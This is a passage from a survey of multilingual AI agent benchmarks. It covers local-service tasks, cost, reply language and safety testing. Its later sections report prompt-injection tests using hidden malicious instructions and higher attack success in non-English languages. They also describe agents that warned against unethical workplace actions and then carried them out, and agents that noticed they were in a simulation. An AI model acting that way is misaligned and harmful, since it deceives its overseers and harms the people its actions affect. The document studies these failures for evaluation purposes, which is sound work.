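On BrowseComp, the English test that inspired this one, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have published scores of 84.4% and 83.4%. Lee and colleagues call the lower Korean scores a substantial drop, but the two tests have different questions, and the English scores come from different set-ups. The gap between the models is more interesting, because it grows from one point in English to nearly 16 in Korean. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have less knowledge of the Korean web, or it may perform worse when limited to ten searches.

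Four native speakers shared a sample of 30 questions, with half an hour for each, and solved only one. GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. So a low score on this test doesn't mean an agent fails at something Koreans find easy.

K-BrowseComp covers a narrower range of subjects than "Korean contexts" suggests. Entertainment and media account for 109 of the 300 questions, and the economy and public policy for four. The rules also exclude any source that needs a login, a payment or a downloaded file. This makes the answers easy to check, but it rules out online banking, tax returns and most government forms. A company whose agent has to complete tasks like these in Korea will need other tests as well, because K-BrowseComp only tests whether an agent can find information on the Korean web.

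### Local names on a standard service

In *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025), agents buy football tickets in a simulated shop. *Ticket-Bench* has versions in Portuguese, English, Spanish, German, Italian and French, each based on a national league, with real teams and cities and common local names for the customers. It also translates the function names and descriptions. A customer might want the cheapest match in a certain city against a team that scored more than 20 goals in a given year. The agent looks up the customer's balance, the matches and the league table, then buys a ticket. A program checks that the agent bought the right ticket and nothing else.

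Only the names and the language differ between countries. Each language has 170 tasks, made from 17 question templates with ten versions each. The match schedules are synchronised, so every league has 20 teams, although the real Bundesliga has 18. Buying a ticket requires only a match number, so the Brazilian version never involves Pix, the country's instant-payment system. This uniformity makes languages easier to compare, but a Brazilian ticket seller would learn little about how an agent would handle its checkout.

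*VOICEAGENTBENCH* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) localises what people ask for. It has 6,134 spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. Language models wrote English requests set in everyday Indian life and translated them into the Indian languages, and text-to-speech software turned the requests into audio. Most of the tools come from existing benchmarks, including BFCL. The exception is a set of 21 tools for booking cabs, ordering food and making payments, which are the closest to real Indian services, but only 320 of the requests (5.2%) use them.

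The best system combined the speech recogniser Whisper with Llama 3.3 70B. Averaged over five kinds of task, it filled in tool inputs correctly in 60.6% of cases in English and 39.2% in the Indian languages. For the cab, food and payment tasks, where each tool call depends on the one before, no system scored above 14.8% in English or 4.4% in the Indian languages.

Much of the gap comes from speech recognition errors. Jain and colleagues replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text, which raised scores by at least 24% in the languages other than Hindi. A speech recogniser built for Indian languages recovered roughly half of the loss caused by Whisper's errors. The comparison also mixes two kinds of content, because the English part includes the original benchmark requests as well as the Indian ones. All the speech was synthetic and free of background noise, so scores would probably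 be lower for real callers in noisy places.

### Local documents and number formats

Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, built 200 office tasks for each of eight settings: American and British English, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. Each task belongs to an invented person with a job, a location and a folder of files. Amélie, for example, works for a home-care association in Lyon and wants to settle a colleague's travel claim. The agent has to:

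1. read the claim, which is for 112 km;
2. find the rate in the 2026 mileage table, €0.38 per km;
3. mark the claim as approved in a spreadsheet;
4. email the treasurer the amount, written in the French way as 42,56.

An agent that writes 42.56 fails the task even though the sum is right. An agent also fails if it changes any unrelated file.

Ranaldi and colleagues read 400 failed runs and sorted them by cause. Wrong local formats, such as an American date in an Italian document, caused 6.8% of the failures in English and 21.4% in the other languages. The share was highest in Chinese, at 26.9%. No other cause differed as much between English and the other languages.

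These percentages are shares of failed tasks, not of all tasks. On average, the nine models tested succeeded on about 36% of tasks in the two English settings and 29% in the other six. If the 400 failures are representative, wrong formats caused about 4% of the English tasks and 15% of the others to fail. That 11-point difference is larger than the seven-point gap in success rates, so other kinds of failure must have been slightly rarer outside English. A developer could prevent many format errors by telling the agent to follow the formats in the user's own files.

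However, some of the published WorldBench results look too regular. Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rates on tasks that need two, three, four and five steps are 60.6%, 52.1%, 43.6% and 35.1%, a fall of exactly 8.5 points each time. The other eight models' results also follow straight lines, to within 0.1 points. Real success rates on a few hundred tasks per group would be more uneven. The numbers may come from a fitted statistical model, but the paper presents them as scores. Anyone who wants to rely on small differences in WorldBench should ask for the raw runs.

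The French mileage rate is in Amélie's folder, so the agent doesn't need to find a French rule or use a French service. WorldBench tests agents on local documents and conventions, and all its files are invented.

### Chinese tests can be just as narrow

China is the second main centre of benchmark-making, and its companies have built some of the most detailed tests of everyday services. *VitaBench* (2025) comes from the delivery company Meituan. Its 400 tasks cover three areas (food delivery, restaurants and other local businesses, and travel) and use 66 tools. The customer profiles come from anonymised platform data, and each task combines several real requests. Shops and products are partly real and partly generated. The best model at the time solved 48.3% of the tasks limited to a single area and 30.0% of those that combined areas. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) adds long-term customer preferences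 but keeps the same three areas.

Few American benchmarks draw on real customer requests to this extent. But the tasks reflect what people order through Chinese apps, and they cover the kinds of service that Meituan sells. BabelArena translated the tasks into 23 languages, so its Tamil and Khmer versions still reflect Chinese habits. For a delivery company in Jakarta, translated tasks from a Chinese shop would be no more useful than translated tasks from an American one.

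Li and colleagues, at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, covered more kinds of task, with 374 tasks in 104 scenarios. Their material comes from questions people posted online. Of the ten platforms they name, seven mainly serve China, including Zhihu, Xiaohongshu and Baidu Knows. They acknowledge that most tasks are in Chinese and that the test lacks cultural diversity. The best agent, Manus, solved 35.29% of the tasks, while people solved 69.25%. The agents date from 2025, so this gap has probably changed a lot.

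A developer who reports results on one American and one Chinese benchmark covers two large markets but gives little information about the rest of the world.

### Arabic, African and Latin American services

Arabic now has several tests of tool use, but they mainly test the language. Kubrak and colleagues' test is a translation of BFCL. *From Language to Action in Arabic* (Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 50,810 requests in Modern Standard Arabic and four groups of dialects, so it covers how people ask much better than the translation does. Each request needs at most one call to a function from a fixed list. The paper cuts that list from 36 functions to 27 by merging duplicates, such as two currency converters, and dropping faulty tools.

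Systems had little trouble choosing the right function in AISA-ArabicFC, a 2026 competition on Arabic function calling. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a system that chose the right function 99.8% of the time on the development set and filled in all the inputs exactly in 89.2% of cases. It also had the smallest gap between dialects of the 21 teams. Because the functions are so easy to tell apart, the competition mostly tests how well systems extract values from Arabic sentences.

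*TelcoAgent-Bench* (2026) has tasks in Arabic and English on running a telephone network. Models generally did better in English. *Jais 3* adds a test of Arabic office files. Neither appears to use an Arab country's own services, such as a Saudi government portal or an Egyptian payment app.

No published agent benchmark seems to be built on local African services, although a search could miss a small one. The nearest material is in *AfroBench* (2023), where a model reads a sentence in an African language and picks one of 40 labels, such as "pay_bill" or "transfer", but doesn't carry out the request. These sentences could still help someone write agent tasks, because they are examples of what people might ask for. LoWAgent has working websites in Amharic, but its railway stations are Indian.

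Ticket-Bench is the only benchmark in this section with a clearly Latin American setting. Its language, teams and cities are Brazilian, though its ticket service is not. A company in Nairobi, Cairo or São Paulo will therefore have to write most of its own tasks.

### Choose the services and the authors

The list of services should start from what people ask for. Li and colleagues began with public posts and kept 1,112 that required a tool and that a simple search couldn't answer. Posts are in people's own words, though people who post questions online are not typical of everyone. A company with a help desk can use its own logs.

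The evaluator then has to work out how an agent could use each service in a test. Public websites are the easiest to include. A bank or tax office needs either a test account or a simulated copy. Meituan's researchers based their tools on simplified functions from existing apps, and a Kenyan team could do the same for M-Pesa. A simulated copy should keep the real transfer limits, identity checks and error messages, since these are likely to cause many failures.

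Local authors are most valuable for details that no documentation mentions, such as what "stima ya 500" means. They are also relatively inexpensive. Lee and colleagues had 17 people write questions, some of them researchers and the others recruited through social media. The recruits received 100,000 won (about $60–70) for 10 to 15 questions, or roughly four hours' work. At that rate, a hundred questions would cost between $400 and $700, not including the time needed to check them. The writers could test their drafts on a language model but couldn't use one to write the questions. Without quotas for each subject, they wrote far more about entertainment than about anything else. An evaluator can avoid this by giving each author a list of services to cover.

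Another option is to have models write some of the tasks. For each WorldBench setting, people wrote 80 tasks and a model generated another 150 to 180. Forty reviewers per setting, all born and living in the country and paid £12 an hour, then checked whether the tasks suited the person, the local laws and organisations, and the files. Since the final set has 200 tasks, at least 120 must have started as model output. This saves writing time, but reviewers can only correct or reject the model's tasks, so if it never generates one about prepaid electricity, they won't add it.

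Filtering for difficulty can also distort the mix of questions. Lee and colleagues had Claude write 100 additional questions and kept only those that two other models failed. People solved eight of a sample of 30 of these, compared with one of 30 human-written questions, but GPT-5.5 did worse on Claude's questions than on the human-written ones. The filter selected questions that models fail, which aren't necessarily the ones that Koreans ask or find difficult. Lee and colleagues rightly report Claude's questions separately.

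### Check the answers and keep them current

For ordinary tasks, a second person should solve the task without seeing the answer. Li and colleagues had two people do this for every task, with a third to settle disagreements. Other annotators followed the task author's recorded steps to check that they led to the answer.

Blind solving is impractical for tasks as hard as those in K-BrowseComp, so Lee and colleagues instead checked each step against the task author's sources. When a model gave a different answer, they checked whether it might also be right, which is a low-effort way to find questions with two correct answers.

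Answers can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues accepted only answers that don't change, and required a date in any question about something that might. This works for poems and exam papers, but it would exclude ticket prices, train times and available appointments, which are much of what people want from an agent. A simulated service with fixed data solves this problem. Rules can also be dated, like the 2026 mileage table in Amélie's folder.

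If a task has to run on a live website, the evaluator should check that the known solution still works shortly before each round of testing. Li and colleagues found that some agents planned the right steps but failed because a website had shut down. The evaluator should exclude such tasks from the score and report how many were excluded. If many of a country's tasks are excluded, the remaining ones may no longer represent its services.

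### Decide what counts as correct

The French claim shows why format needs its own scoring rule. A treasurer will understand "42.56" in an email, but the same value might cause an error in a file for French accounting software. An Italian reader could take "1.250" to mean 1,250 when the agent meant one and a quarter. The evaluator can score the amount and the format separately, and fail the whole task only when the wrong format would cause a real problem.

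Another check is to score an agent that does nothing. About 15% of the tasks in Ticket-Bench have no suitable match, and the right result is to buy no ticket. These tasks are a good way to catch agents that buy one anyway, but an agent that never bought a ticket would score about 15% on the benchmark, higher than four of the small models Almeida and colleagues tested scored. A report should give this score beside the others or score the impossible tasks separately.

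Making a task easy to score can make it less natural. Li and colleagues wanted answers that a program could match word for word, so their annotators rewrote open questions to have a single answer. They acknowledge that some of the rewritten questions are unlike anything a person would ask. *VitaBench* instead lists conditions for each task, such as a restaurant within 500 metres, and uses a model judge to check whether the agent's solution meets them. This method can accept several good solutions, but a team working in Swahili would first have to test whether the judge handles Swahili text well enough.

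### Comparing countries when the tasks differ

Native tasks differ between countries, so a lower score in one country may only mean that its tasks are harder. Ranaldi and colleagues make this point about their own results and warn against treating the differences in scores as effects of language.

A Kenyan company choosing between two agents can ignore this objection, because both agents can attempt the same Kenyan tasks. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent serves Kenyans as well as it serves Americans has to address it.

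One remedy is to match the sets as closely as possible. Each WorldBench setting has the same number of tasks and a similar mix of topics, applications, scoring rules and solution lengths. Comparing the American and British sets is a simple check on this matching, because they were written separately but in the same language. No model's scores on these two sets differ by more than 1.7 points, while the two best models' scores on the American English and Chinese sets differ by about 20 points. The irregularities in WorldBench's results weaken this evidence, but the check is still a good one, and other benchmark authors could copy it by having two teams write tasks for the same country.

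Testing several models also helps. These are pass^3 scores from Ticket-Bench:

| Model | English | French | Spanish | German | Portuguese | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Sabiá-3.1 (Brazil) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

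This version of pass^3 gives slightly higher scores than the usual one, because a task that the agent solves in two of three attempts counts as (2/3)³, or about 0.3, instead of zero.

Italian was Gemini's worst language but one of Qwen3-32B's two best, so harder tasks alone probably don't explain Gemini's result. The Portuguese results are less clear. The three strongest models all scored 0.86 or 0.87, slightly below their English scores, and a few harder or faulty tasks could explain the difference.

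Human baselines can show whether one country's tasks are harder than another's for people who know the local services, but only if they are measured under the same conditions in every country. People solved 69.25% of the LiveAgentBench tasks but 15% of the K-BrowseComp sample, which included model-written questions. These figures can't be used to compare how well Chinese and Korean people use the web, because the Korean questions were designed to have hard-to-find answers and the solvers had only half an hour for each.

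The most informative design combines native and translated tasks. Suppose evaluators write one set of tasks in Kenya and another in the US, then translate each set into the other language. An agent might get these invented scores:

| Tasks written in | English version | Swahili version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 71% |
| Kenya | 66% | 58% |

The agent scores eight or nine points lower in Swahili than in English on both sets of tasks. It scores 13 or 14 points lower on the Kenyan tasks than on the American ones, in either language. An evaluator with only the translated American tasks would have reported 71% for Swahili and missed more than half of the total drop.

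The table doesn't show whether the Kenyan tasks are harder or the agent doesn't know Kenyan services. The evaluators could give the Kenyan tasks to Kenyans and the American ones to Americans, with the same time limit. If both groups solve about 90%, the difference in the agent's scores probably comes from its lack of local knowledge. They could also give the agent a page explaining how M-Pesa and prepaid meters work. A large improvement would also suggest that the agent lacked this knowledge, and the company could use the page in its product.

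Jain and colleagues have three of the four combinations for India: the original requests in English, Indian requests in English, and the same Indian requests in Indian languages. Their main results merge the first two. Reporting them separately would show how much the Indian content matters when the language stays English. Translating the original requests into Hindi would add the fourth combination.

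## Measure consistency, cost and safety as well as task success

Two agents can solve the same share of Swahili tasks, yet one may suit a company much better than the other. One may succeed on different tasks on each run, use twice as much computing, confirm orders in English instead of Swahili, or help with a fraud that the other would refuse. BabelArena reports recent measurements of repeatability, cost and reply language. The evidence on safety comes from several separate studies, which don't fully agree.

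### Success and repeatability in 23 languages

Kuang and colleagues ran five models on the BabelArena tasks, with three attempts per task and medium reasoning effort. They divided the languages into three groups: seven high-resource (including English and Chinese), eight medium-resource (including Hindi and Thai) and eight low-resource (including Tamil, Lao and Kazakh).

| Model | Pass@1, high | Pass@1, medium | Pass@1, low | Pass^3, high | Pass^3, medium | Pass^3, low |
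|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 34.3% | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 34.3% | 33.6% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 27.4% | 25.8% | 21.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 32.4% | 29.5% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 26.3% | 25.1% | 21.9% |

Pass@1 was between 5.7 points (Qwen-3.7-Max) and 9.5 points (Gemini) lower in the low-resource language group than in the high-resource group, and pass^3 was 4.4 to 6.4 points lower. The ratio of pass^3 to pass@1 changed by about 0.02 or less for every model, so the agents solved fewer tasks in the low-resource languages but repeated their successes about as reliably. This may not hold for other agents, since in SEATauBench the same ratio was clearly lower in Thai than in English.

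The kind of task affected scores more than the language group did. Gemini's average pass@1 across all 23 languages was 71.4% on the customer-service tasks of τ³-Bench and 18.6% on DeepPlanning. No model led on all four tests. Gemini did best on τ³-Bench, Claude on ClawEval (a mixed set of autonomous tasks), and Qwen-3.8-Max on VitaBench and DeepPlanning.

Claude's narrow lead over Qwen-3.8-Max in the table is weak evidence that it performs better. Qwen-3.8-Max's pass@1 is exactly 0.1 points below Claude's in every language group, which implies an overall average of 47.8%. Its published scores on the four tests, however, average 49.2%, above Claude's 47.9%. For the other models, the averages from the language groups and the tests differ by no more than about half a point, so one of Qwen-3.8-Max's two sets of scores probably contains an error.

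The agents may not have caused the whole fall between language groups, because translation quality was also lower in the low-resource group. In OmnilingualGAIA2, translation defects caused about a third of Claude's failures on tasks that it could solve in English, and most of the languages in that benchmark have far more training text than Lao or Khmer. That share can't be applied to BabelArena, but it is large enough that the fall of 6 to 10 points is better treated as an upper estimate of the fall caused by the agents themselves.

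### What a run costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and developers usually charge by the token. A sentence in Tamil or Burmese typically takes more tokens than the same sentence in English. Kuang and colleagues compared the two on the same VitaBench tasks. These are the averages for low-resource languages, as multiples of English:

| Model | Turns | Input tokens | Output tokens |
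|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 1.66 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.97 | 1.92 | 1.60 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1.16 | 1.90 | 1.15 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 1.01 | 1.80 | 1.54 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 1.03 | 1.69 | 1.65 |

The number of turns hardly changed, so most of the extra input comes from the text itself. The system instructions, tool descriptions and first request took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many tokens as in English, and the agent reads them again on every turn. A company that keeps its tool descriptions in English would probably avoid some of these extra tokens.

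A comparison on τ³-Bench supports this explanation. It includes only pairs of runs that succeeded in both languages with the same number of turns and tool calls. The runs in the low-resource language still used 1.6 to 3.2 times as many input tokens. The highest figure, for Claude, is the least certain because it comes from only 45 pairs.

Some tasks also take more steps in low-resource languages. In DeepPlanning's shopping tasks, agents made 1.31 to 1.80 times as many tool calls in these languages, and repeated product searches accounted for between half and four-fifths of the increase. In one Telugu run, Qwen-3.8-Max found the same four products as in English but needed 201 tool calls instead of 25, and both runs count as successes. The benchmark's simple word-matching search probably accounts for part of the difference.

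Agents do not always cost much more to run in languages other than English. On VitaBench, the models used 0.78 to 1.23 times as many input tokens in the high-resource language group as in English. Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest ratio and also took fewer turns.

For a buyer, the most useful figure is the cost per solved task, the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose an agent costs 10 cents per run in English and solves half the tasks, while in Lao it costs 19 cents and solves 44%. Each solved task then costs 20 cents in English and about 43 cents in Lao. Evaluators should use actual bills where possible, because output tokens usually cost more than input tokens and many developers discount repeated text.

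### Replies that switch to English

BabelArena also measures whether the agent keeps to the user's language. Gemini-3.7-Flash checks everything the user would see, including remarks before tool calls and the text of any documents the agent produces. A run fails this check if any passage is in the wrong language. Names, codes and required English labels don't count as errors, and the result doesn't affect the task score.

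All five models kept to the user's language less often in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group. Gemini's rate fell from 98.6% of runs to 83.8%, and Claude's from 90.4% to 86.7%. The high-resource averages include English, where an agent can't make the usual mistake of switching to English. If Claude never changed language in its English runs, its average for the other six high-resource languages was 88.8%, only 2.1 points above its low-resource average.

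GPT-5.6-Terra kept to the right language most often in all three groups, even though Claude solved more tasks. The rates differed even more between tests, with Claude doing so in 98.5% of VitaBench runs but only 61.8% of DeepPlanning runs.

Kuang and colleagues examined 2,000 DeepPlanning and ClawEval runs that failed this check, and 91.2% of the language switches were to English. Many of the switches were brief. In 13 of the 20 DeepPlanning runs they read closely, the agent wrote an English sentence such as "Let me compile a travel plan now" before giving the plan. A Thai customer might find this odd, but a cancellation notice in English would be a much more serious problem. Both get the same all-or-nothing score, so an evaluator should report the language of the final answer separately from that of brief remarks along the way.

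### Loops and missing tool calls

To see how agents fail, which success rates don't show, Kuang and colleagues had Gemini-3.7-Flash choose the main error in each of 1,600 failed VitaBench runs, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. The most common error in every language was a wrong or incomplete final result. Thai and Tamil had larger shares of tool-use errors and of problems with the flow of the run, particularly loops in which the agent repeated steps without progress. Tamil also had the largest share of explicitly language-related errors, such as passing a value in the wrong language.

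The models also had different weaknesses. In 22% of GPT-5.6-Terra's failures, the main error was not making a required tool call, while Gemini more often ignored information or drew a wrong conclusion.

These are shares of failures, and the sample has the same number of failures from each language, so they don't show how often a Thai run gets stuck. The labelling instructions also required at least one agent error for every failed run, so the chart includes an agent error even when a faulty translation or a judge's mistake caused the failure. The results are a good reason to look for loops in Thai and Tamil runs, but an evaluator should count loops as a share of all runs and check some of them by hand.

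### MAPS: four English tests in eleven more languages

An agent that is less capable in another language may also be easier to misuse. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) tested both capability and safety by translating four English benchmarks into eleven languages. It used 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA, 140 hard maths problems, 100 software repairs from SWE-bench, and 400 tasks from Agent Security Bench, which tests whether attackers can make an agent act unsafely. Only the instructions were translated, while the tools, websites and code stayed in English. Each benchmark had its own agent, which ran three times in each language.

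| Result | English | Average of the other languages | Instructions first translated to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on GAIA | 47.4% | 35.8% | 42.0% |
| Successful attacks | 32.7% | 47.3% | 40.4% |

Hofman and colleagues report that switching from English to other languages reduced performance on GAIA by up to 16% and increased vulnerability by up to 27%. Both figures appear to be percentage points, since their table gives the average GAIA loss as 12%. The average loss was only 0.1 points on the maths problems and 1.3 points on the software repairs.

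They attribute the contrast to the amount of ordinary language in each task. Equations and code stay the same in every version, whereas almost all of a GAIA question changes. When they ran the GAIA agent on the maths problems, its score didn't drop outside English either, which suggests that the difference comes from the tasks and not the agents. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from only four benchmarks.

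Translating the instructions into English first recovered about half of both losses. This doesn't establish Hofman and colleagues' conclusion that translation errors alone can't explain the gap, because if a detail was lost when a question was translated into Korean, translating it back into English won't restore it. Native speakers judged that 94.2% of a large sample of the translations could still be answered, but when Kim and colleagues repaired the GAIA part of MAPS in five languages, the average gap for newer models shrank by 61%. MAPS therefore probably overstates the loss in task performance.

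The increase in successful attacks is harder to interpret because the paper states in one place that the attack texts were left unchanged and in another that direct translations of them succeeded. A company would want to know which version was used, because an English attack on an agent working in Hindi is a different risk from an attack in Hindi.

The models are also dated. The GAIA agent ran on OpenAI's o1 and the security agent on GPT-5-mini. Later tests with stronger models still find performance gaps, but newer safety results are more mixed.

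### Newer tests of harmful requests

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models 108 requests for plainly unethical actions at work, such as excluding job applicants because of their sex. The models had 21 ordinary office tools. The requests came in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, with and without system instructions to consider whether a request is ethical and refuse if it isn't.

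The models took harmful actions in 2.76% of runs with those instructions and 13.64% without them. Language had a less uniform effect. With the instructions, 14 of the 30 models did worse in Hindi than in English, four did better and 12 were tied, mostly with no harmful actions in either language. Harmful actions were also more common in Portuguese than in English. Without the instructions, they were more common in Hindi and Spanish than in English. Chinese showed no clear difference from English in either case. Some models were far from the average. One small open model acted on about 1% of the requests in English and 40% in Hindi.

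A model translated the requests from Portuguese, and Bonás and colleagues did not have bilingual reviewers check the translations systematically. They point out that translation into Portuguese can't explain the Portuguese result. Translation into English could still explain it, though, for example if the English versions sound more obviously wrong.

Some models objected in words but took the harmful action anyway. The model judge put 8.57% of the runs with a substantive tool call in this category. The exact share is uncertain, because correcting for the judge's errors on a small Portuguese sample gives about 13%, with a range of 5% to 24%. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls from these runs in a simulated company, 69% changed its records. A safety test that checks only the agent's replies would miss all of these cases.

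Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, separated the decision to use a tool from the answer that follows. They gave ten models harmful requests, each referring to a web page, in English and six other languages. The models agreed to fetch the page for 46.9% of the requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Fetching a page may do no harm by itself, but an agent that does so has missed its first chance to refuse.

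Four commercial models from 2025 fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the increase was not simply a result of using tools more often. In two newer, medium-sized open models, the rate for harmful requests was on average only about seven or eight percentage points higher outside English.

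A low rate of harmful answers can be misleading. Four smaller open models gave harmful answers less often outside English. Nawal and colleagues used a model to classify the non-harmful answers these models gave when they had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. It classified only 40.0% as real refusals. In another 51.5%, the tested model misunderstood the request, wrote nothing useful or said that it had trouble with the language. An upgrade that improves a model's Hindi could therefore also make it more harmful.

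*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested three other models and found that misuse did not consistently increase in lower-resource languages, even though the models handled harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages. The effect of language therefore depends on the model and the test, so safety in Hindi or Swahili can't be estimated by subtracting a fixed amount from the English score.

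An agent can avoid harmful actions and still complete legitimate tasks. Bonás and colleagues paired 11 of their harmful requests with legitimate tasks that need the same tools. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed the legitimate tasks in every language and took no harmful action on the paired requests. The models as a group completed 82.8% of the legitimate tasks.

### The joint exercise of the AI safety institutes

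In 2025, AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tested agents together in their international network's third joint exercise. The full report is *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026). Singapore led the multilingual part and ran the tests, while the other participants translated the tasks and graded the runs in their languages. The UK led a separate part on cybersecurity, which did not compare languages.

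The multilingual part had 156 tasks, 77 on fraud and 79 on leaking sensitive information. Each task had versions in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from existing English benchmarks, but Kenya contributed ten new fraud tasks. The tools were simulated. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, in others a harmless task led the agent to text containing hidden malicious instructions, and in the rest the user made a harmless request that was vague or risky.

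The report doesn't name the two models that served as agents. Agent A was a larger commercial model and agent B a smaller open one. These are the pass rates for seven of the languages:

| Language | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | 40% | 20% |
| Telugu | about 33% | about 14% |

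Overall pass rates for fraud and data leakage were similar, at about 35%. Agent A did best in English, but agent B did better in French. Each result comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a difference of less than about 10 points could easily be due to chance. Agent A's gap between English and Telugu is much larger than that.

Korea's comparison of individual tasks is stronger evidence than the averages. Of 239 matched pairs of runs, 50 passed only in English and nine passed only in Korean. Differences between the people who graded the two versions could explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

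An agent passed a malicious task by refusing it, but failed a harmless task if it refused or couldn't complete it. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because of execution problems. The low pass rates therefore reflect both unsafe behaviour and an inability to complete tasks. France recommended a separate pass rate for each type of situation, and Korea recommended a separate refusal rate.

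An agent could also look safer because it is less capable. Agents sometimes resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the agents were less able to follow the hidden text, because tools failed more often and many harmful tasks ended half finished. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, which fits what Nawal and colleagues found in small models.

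The earlier *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two chat models in ten languages and found that safety outside English was usually slightly worse, but within 10 to 15 points of the English results. Seah and colleagues report that even the best agent results were below the worst category in that exercise. The models and tasks were different, so the size of the drop means little, but a good chat safety score is not enough to approve an agent.

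**Translation.** The teams agreed to follow the coding habits of each language, so they usually left tool names in English and translated names and messages only where that was realistic. Some names still differed between a task and its tool, which caused failures. In Telugu, agents sometimes converted a person's name back to Latin letters, and the tool found no match. The Hindi version replaced the Kenyan service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. This work needed a lot of human review, which was particularly tiring in Farsi because right-to-left text was mixed with left-to-right code.

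The simulated tools caused problems in every language. For example, a GitHub search tool didn't accept a common search format, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues recommend copying the formats of real services.

One model judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. Some appendices give higher figures that don't fit these ranges, up to 65% for one judge on data leakage in Mandarin. The participants recommend agreeing in advance on what counts as a pass in each situation, and reading the whole run as well as the final answer. Korea's team found runs in which the agent warned against a task and then did it, and others in which it used the harmful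 tool and then refused.

The Canadian team also tried a small safety filter, which flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud requests and 96.5% of the data-leakage requests. The 96.5% matches 28 of the 29 openly malicious requests, so the team probably left out the harmless ones. Before using such a filter, a company would need to know how many ordinary Telugu requests it blocks.

### A minimum set of measures for each language

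No safety benchmark will cover every language that a company needs. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, place only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages above the lowest of four levels of readiness for such tests. An evaluator who writes tasks for one of the others can still report the same basic figures, next to the English results on the same tasks:

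| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Success | Pass@1, with the number of tasks and a 95% interval |
| Repeatability | Pass^3, from three attempts at every task |
| Cost | Tokens and tool calls per run, and cost per solved task |
| Reply language | Share of final answers in the user's language; brief switches counted separately |
| Stuck runs | Share of all runs that loop or reach the limit on steps or text |
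| Harmful requests | Shares refused, carried out, partly carried out, and attempted without success |
| Hidden instructions | Share followed, and share of the original tasks still completed |
| Harmless requests | Shares completed, wrongly refused, and failed for technical reasons |
| Quality of the test | Share of checked tasks with translation defects, and the judge's agreement with speakers of the language |

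The safety figures should come from the agent's actions as well as its words, and from enough tasks. An agent that takes no harmful action in 100 tests could still take one in up to about 3% of cases, which would be too high for a bank that handles thousands of transfers a day. The harmful and harmless tasks should use the same tools, so that an agent doesn't look safe only because it can't make a transfer.

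With invented figures, the Nairobi bank's safety entry for Swahili might read: "Of 100 harmful requests, the agent refused 81, carried out 4, and attempted 15 without success. Of 100 harmless requests, it completed 83, refused 6, and failed 11 for technical reasons." The bank would have to deal with the four harmful actions before launch. It should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a more capable model might carry out the 15 harmful requests that this one attempted and failed.
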